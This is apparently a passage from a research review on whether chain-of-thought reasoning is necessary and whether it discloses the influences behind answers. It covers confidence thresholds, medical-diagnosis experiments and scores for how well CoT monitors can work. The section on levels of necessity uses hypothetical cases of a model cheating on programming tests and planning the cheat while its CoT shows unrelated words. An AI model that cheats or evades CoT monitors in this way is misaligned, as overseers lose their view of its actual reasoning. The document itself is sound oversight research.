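The team tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on seven datasets, including GSM8K, GPQA and StrategyQA. As an upper limit, they calculated the score of an ideal policy that uses CoT exactly when the direct answer is wrong. This policy gets a question right whenever the model is right in at least one condition, so subtracting one condition's score from the policy's score gives the share of questions the model got right only in the other condition. GPT-OSS-20B scored 54.1% directly and 79.9% with CoT, and the ideal policy scored 85.0%, so the model was right only with CoT on 30.9% of questions and only directly on 5.1%. When it answered directly, it missed 39% of the questions it got right with CoT. The same calculation gives 24% for Qwen3-32B and 33% for Qwen3-8B. These figures come from single attempts with some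 randomness, so a few of the misses will be due to chance.

For a realistic test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to choose a threshold meant to keep accuracy within 1 point of that achieved by using CoT on every question. They then applied the threshold to the rest. The table shows the most economical measure for each model. The figures for random choice and direct-answer accuracy follow from the results they report.

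| | GPT-OSS-20B, margin | Qwen3-32B, P(True) | Qwen3-8B, P(True) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions sent to CoT | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy lost by using confidence (points) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy lost by choosing as many questions at random (points) | 8.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Direct answers that were right, high confidence | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Direct answers that were right, low confidence | 39% | 60% | 56% |

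High confidence was a fairly good sign that the model didn't need CoT, but low confidence was a poor sign that it did, because both Qwen models answered more than half of their low-confidence questions correctly without CoT. For example, when asked where to put a glass after drinking from it, a model correctly chose the dishwasher, but its P(True) was only 0.59, so the policy ran the CoT anyway. This is partly due to the choice of threshold, since a policy that must not lose accuracy has to use CoT for most doubtful questions.

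No measure worked well for every model. The margin let GPT-OSS-20B skip CoT on about a third of questions, but let neither Qwen model skip it on any. P(True) let Qwen3-32B skip CoT on about a quarter of questions, but GPT-OSS-20B on less than 5%. Verbalised confidence let every model skip it on almost none. To test need with confidence, one would first have to choose the measure and threshold using questions with known answers.

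The savings also depended on the task. On GSM8K, direct accuracy was so low that even the ideal policy could skip few CoTs. On GPQA, the ideal policy could have skipped more, but the models couldn't distinguish their correct direct answers from their incorrect ones.

*Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image segmentation, where a model has to mark the part of a picture that a question refers to. The paper treats attention concentrated on one region as a sign of confidence. In its examples, CoT made results worse when the model was already confident of the correct region, and typically helped when attention was spread out. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the pattern holds.

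Confidence measures, at best, whether the direct answer is right. It can't show whether CoT would correct a wrong answer, and the three models were wrong both with and without CoT on 12% to 16% of questions.

### A direct probability below 1%

Bürger and colleagues count a CoT as necessary only if the direct probability of one particular answer, which they call the target, is below 1%. In their medical tests, the target is the correct diagnosis.

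This standard is demanding. Suppose the model gives the target answer just under 1% of the time when answering directly and 60% of the time with CoT. Even if every sample that would have reached the target directly also reached it with CoT, at least 59 of every 60 target answers given with CoT depended on the CoT.

The standard also rules out questions that a model can often get right by guessing, so Bürger and colleagues used three hard tasks with many options:

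- In the thyroid task, the model chooses among 10 diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient.
- DDXPlus consists of synthetic patient interviews with 48 possible diagnoses.
- In the Olympic task, the model predicts which of 14 sports an athlete competed in from facts such as height, weight and country.

A model that guesses evenly among the options would give the correct thyroid diagnosis 10% of the time and the correct DDXPlus diagnosis about 2% of the time, both above the 1% limit. The criterion therefore leaves out many questions where the model has no idea of the answer, and keeps those where it has in effect ruled out the right one.

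The model may rule out the right answer because it misjudges the case, or because it favours certain answer codes, as some small models did on multiple-choice tests. The thyroid diagnoses had single-letter codes, such as F for primary hypothyroidism and G for the compensated form. Changing the letter for each diagnosis from patient to patient would help separate these explanations.

A confidence test could miss some of these cases. If the model puts 95% of its probability on one wrong diagnosis, a policy based on the margin would accept that answer without CoT, even though the model needs CoT to answer correctly.

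### What the reasoning is needed for

A model may need its CoT for most of a task but not for the part an overseer cares about. Bürger and colleagues therefore define levels of necessity relative to the property a monitor is trying to detect, such as whether a patient's age influenced a diagnosis or whether a model cheated on a programming task. The examples in the table are based on their hypothetical cases of cheating.

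| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model need not require the CoT to reach its answer | The task is easy, and the model writes code that simply returns the results the tests expect |
| 1 | The model needs the CoT to reach its answer | The model needs the CoT to understand the task and see that it can't solve it honestly, but can then decide to cheat in one pass |
| 2 | The model needs the CoT to process the monitored property | Thoughts of cheating influence the necessary reasoning at several points, but no pass is devoted to them |
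| 3.*m* | Processing the property takes at least *m* consecutive passes devoted mainly to it | The cheat is complicated, and the model has to plan it in several steps |

Each level includes the conditions of the levels before it. At Level 1, the CoT can't be post-hoc, but it could still omit the decision to cheat.

Level 3.*m* doesn't guarantee disclosure either, because a model could write unrelated words while it works on the cheat internally. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work once *m* is large enough, as long as training hasn't rewarded the model for evading monitors, the model writes legibly, and it has little control over what its CoT reveals.

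### Scoring disclosure

To find out whether a necessary CoT discloses what shaped the answer, the team starts from the deletion experiment described earlier. Let *p* be the rate of target answers when a given fact, or attribute, is in the prompt and *q* the rate when it is missing, both with CoT. The minimum share of target answers that the attribute influenced is

*R* = (*p* − *q*) / *p*

Let *a* be the share of the CoTs behind those answers that use the attribute in their reasoning. The score, which Guan and colleagues had introduced in earlier work on monitoring, is

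score = *a* / *R*, or 1 if that is smaller

In a hypothetical example, an attribute raises the rate of target answers from 40% to 50%, so *R* is 20%. If only 2% of the CoTs use the attribute in their reasoning, the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A score below 1 means that the attribute's influence appears in the CoTs less often than it must have occurred.

*R* can be far below the true figure. Suppose a model always relies on one laboratory value when it is available, and is then always right. When the value is missing, the model still reaches the same diagnosis half the time from other evidence. *R* is then 50%, although the value influenced every answer. If *R* is too low, the score is too high, so this error can't create a false failure.

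Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out what such a score can establish. They consider only the answers that the attribute caused, meaning those that the model would not have given without it, and ask for what share of these a monitor detects the influence in the CoT. They prove that this share lies between

(*a* + *R* − 1) / *R* (or 0 if that is negative) and *a* / *R* (or 1 if that is smaller)

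In the invented case, the share lies between 0 and 0.1. A low score is therefore strong evidence of poor disclosure, but a high score is much weaker evidence of good disclosure. If 30% of the CoTs used the attribute, the score would be 1, but the share's lower limit would still be 0, because all the CoTs that used it might belong to the 80% of answers that the model would have given anyway.

A model can also improve by one limit and get worse by the other. Fu and colleagues trained small models to describe how added information affected their answers, and disclosure generally improved by both limits. But for one version of Qwen3.5-4B, tested on logic problems with a suggested answer, an overall score rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit and fell by 6.22 when based on the lower limit.

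A model could also get a perfect score by claiming that every attribute influenced it. Bürger and colleagues don't penalise false claims, because their experiment can't prove that an attribute had no influence.

The test also cannot show which individual CoTs an attribute influenced. Repeating each run without the attribute, using the same random seed, and checking whether the answer changes would not solve this. Removing a fact slightly alters the token probabilities, so the text can change by chance. Two runs could produce identical CoTs with the attribute but different answers without it, and this method would then label the same text as influenced in one run and not in the other. The test of necessity therefore applies to a single question, and the test of disclosure applies to many CoTs written for that question.

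#### Guarding against chance

The researchers calculated a score for a patient and an attribute only if deleting the attribute lowered the rate of target answers by more than 8 points. Very small effects would make *R* unreliable, and might only mean that the attribute occasionally changes a close decision. With 1,000 CoTs in each condition, an attribute with no effect would pass this filter at most about once in 5,500 times. The thyroid task had about 11,000 combinations of patient and attribute, so around two might pass by chance. The researchers also required an attribute to pass for more than five patients with the same diagnosis.

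They used one batch of CoTs to choose the combinations and a fresh batch to calculate the scores. Some combinations pass the filter only because random variation made their effect look large. If *R* were calculated from the same batch, it would be too high for these combinations and the score would be too low, making monitoring look worse than it is.

### Influences missing from the text

In the thyroid results described earlier, the patient's sex had an influence of at least 19% and the query on thyroxine (a thyroid hormone) at least 24%. These results give Qwen3-8B scores close to 0. On DDXPlus, the patient's sex and age also scored well below 1 when the CoT was necessary. Scores for a family history of anaemia and for the host city of an athlete's Games were also below 1, but not significantly.

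These results depend on the language model that judged the CoTs. The model being tested often began its CoT by restating the patient's record, so the judge had to distinguish facts that the model merely mentioned from facts it used in its reasoning. In one published CoT, the model states at the start that the patient is a 61-year-old male and never mentions his sex again. The researchers compared 498 of the judge's labels with their own and found 93% to 95% agreement. They counted doubtful cases as disclosure, which raises the scores. Even if the judge had missed real use of the patient's sex in one CoT out of 20, the score would be only about 0.05/0.19, or 0.26.

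The result for the thyroxine entry has a more serious weakness. In the example records, the deleted sentence reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use." This adds little, because the previous sentence already states that the patient isn't taking thyroxine. Removing it might therefore change the answers because of its wording rather than its medical content. Requiring more than five patients rules out a quirk of a single prompt, but not an effect of wording, since the records share a template. We could hardly expect a CoT to include such an effect. Replacing the sentence with an equally uninformative one would test for it. The objection applies less to the patient's sex, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women.

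The team also tested questions with a hint about the answer. As expected, Qwen3-8B didn't need its CoT to give the hinted answer, so none of its results met the standard for necessity. Two of the other models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, met the standard on some questions, where they almost never gave the hinted answer directly but did give it with CoT. Their disclosure scores were still below 1. This somewhat surprised Bürger and colleagues, because researchers often explain unmentioned hints by assuming the model settled on the hinted answer before it began to write.

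### Where the influence enters

Low scores on necessary CoTs show that disclosure can fail at Level 1. The model might still have taken the patient's sex into account in one pass at the end. The researchers checked this in another experiment on patients with compensated hypothyroidism, in which the hormone TSH is raised but thyroxine is still normal.

They started with CoTs written for records that lacked the attribute. Using early answering at 20 evenly spaced points in each CoT, they found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. Then they put the attribute back into the record but left the CoT's text and the network's stored internal state for that text unchanged. The network had a single pass to use the attribute and answer.

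If the model could apply the influence in that pass, restoring the attribute should have had about its full effect. On average, restoring it had only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to depend on the necessary reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. This evidence comes from only 13 patients for one attribute and 14 for the other.

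In a variant, the researchers kept the CoT's words fixed but let the model recalculate its internal state with the attribute in its context. The figures rose only to about 8% and 22%. Most of the effect thus appears to require the model to write different words, even though those words don't mention the attribute.

Two published CoTs suggest how that could happen. With the full record of the 61-year-old man, the model called a thyroxine level of 114 normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. With his sex deleted, it called the same level "a bit low" and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism. A reader would see a judgement about a hormone level and no mention of sex. But these are single samples, and the model made the same change in a CoT for the record with his age deleted, so they don't prove that it happened this way.

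Bürger and colleagues suggest other explanations. The model might apply different normal ranges to men and women without saying so, or it might reason explicitly about sex internally and leave that out of the text. They add that any of these could also explain omissions in unnecessary CoTs, where researchers usually assume the reasoning is post-hoc.

The 7% and 14% may be too low because of where in the CoT the team measured them. In individual CoTs, the probability of the right diagnosis mostly rose in one jump. The first test point after the jump could be up to a twentieth of the CoT later, and by then the model may already have written down its conclusion. A single pass would then have little chance of changing the answer, even if it could have done so a few sentences earlier.

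### Prompts, models and the missing level

The finding that a CoT was necessary depends on one way of prompting for a direct answer. The researchers prefilled "The final answer is:" and gave no solved examples in the prompt. Examples or filler tokens can greatly raise direct accuracy on some tasks, and examples might also teach a model how this dataset separates similar diagnoses. If a better prompt raised the probability of the right diagnosis above 1%, the case would fall back to Level 0, and the CoT might be post-hoc.

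The phrase probably didn't block the right answer, since it produced correct diagnoses more and more often as the team placed it later in the CoT. But a partial CoT also gives the model context that a bare prompt lacks. A stricter test would measure the direct probability under several good prompts and keep only the questions where it stays below 1% under all of them. Even on those questions, fine-tuning might remove the need for CoT.

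The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which limited the team to models of at most 31 billion parameters. Larger models may make more of these diagnoses without a CoT, so researchers would need harder questions to test them. The behaviour was also benign, and a model has no obvious reason to hide that it considered a patient's sex. The omissions therefore show that a necessary CoT can leave out an influence without any attempt at concealment, but they don't show how often a model would leave out a harmful plan.

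The levels could reconcile the thyroid results with the claim by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that monitors can read necessary reasoning. Bürger and colleagues believe the tasks in that earlier study required long stretches of reasoning about what the monitor was looking for. If so, those tasks were at Level 3.*m*, while the unmentioned influences on the diagnoses have only been shown to reach Level 2. However, nobody has measured the level of the earlier tasks.

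The prediction that monitoring will work at Level 3.*m* is also hard to refute, because Bürger and colleagues give no value for *m*. If monitoring failed on a task that needed ten dedicated passes, a defender could reply that ten was too few. Researchers could test the prediction better by taking a single task, lengthening the calculation that a model must do with a particular attribute, and recording the disclosure score at each length.
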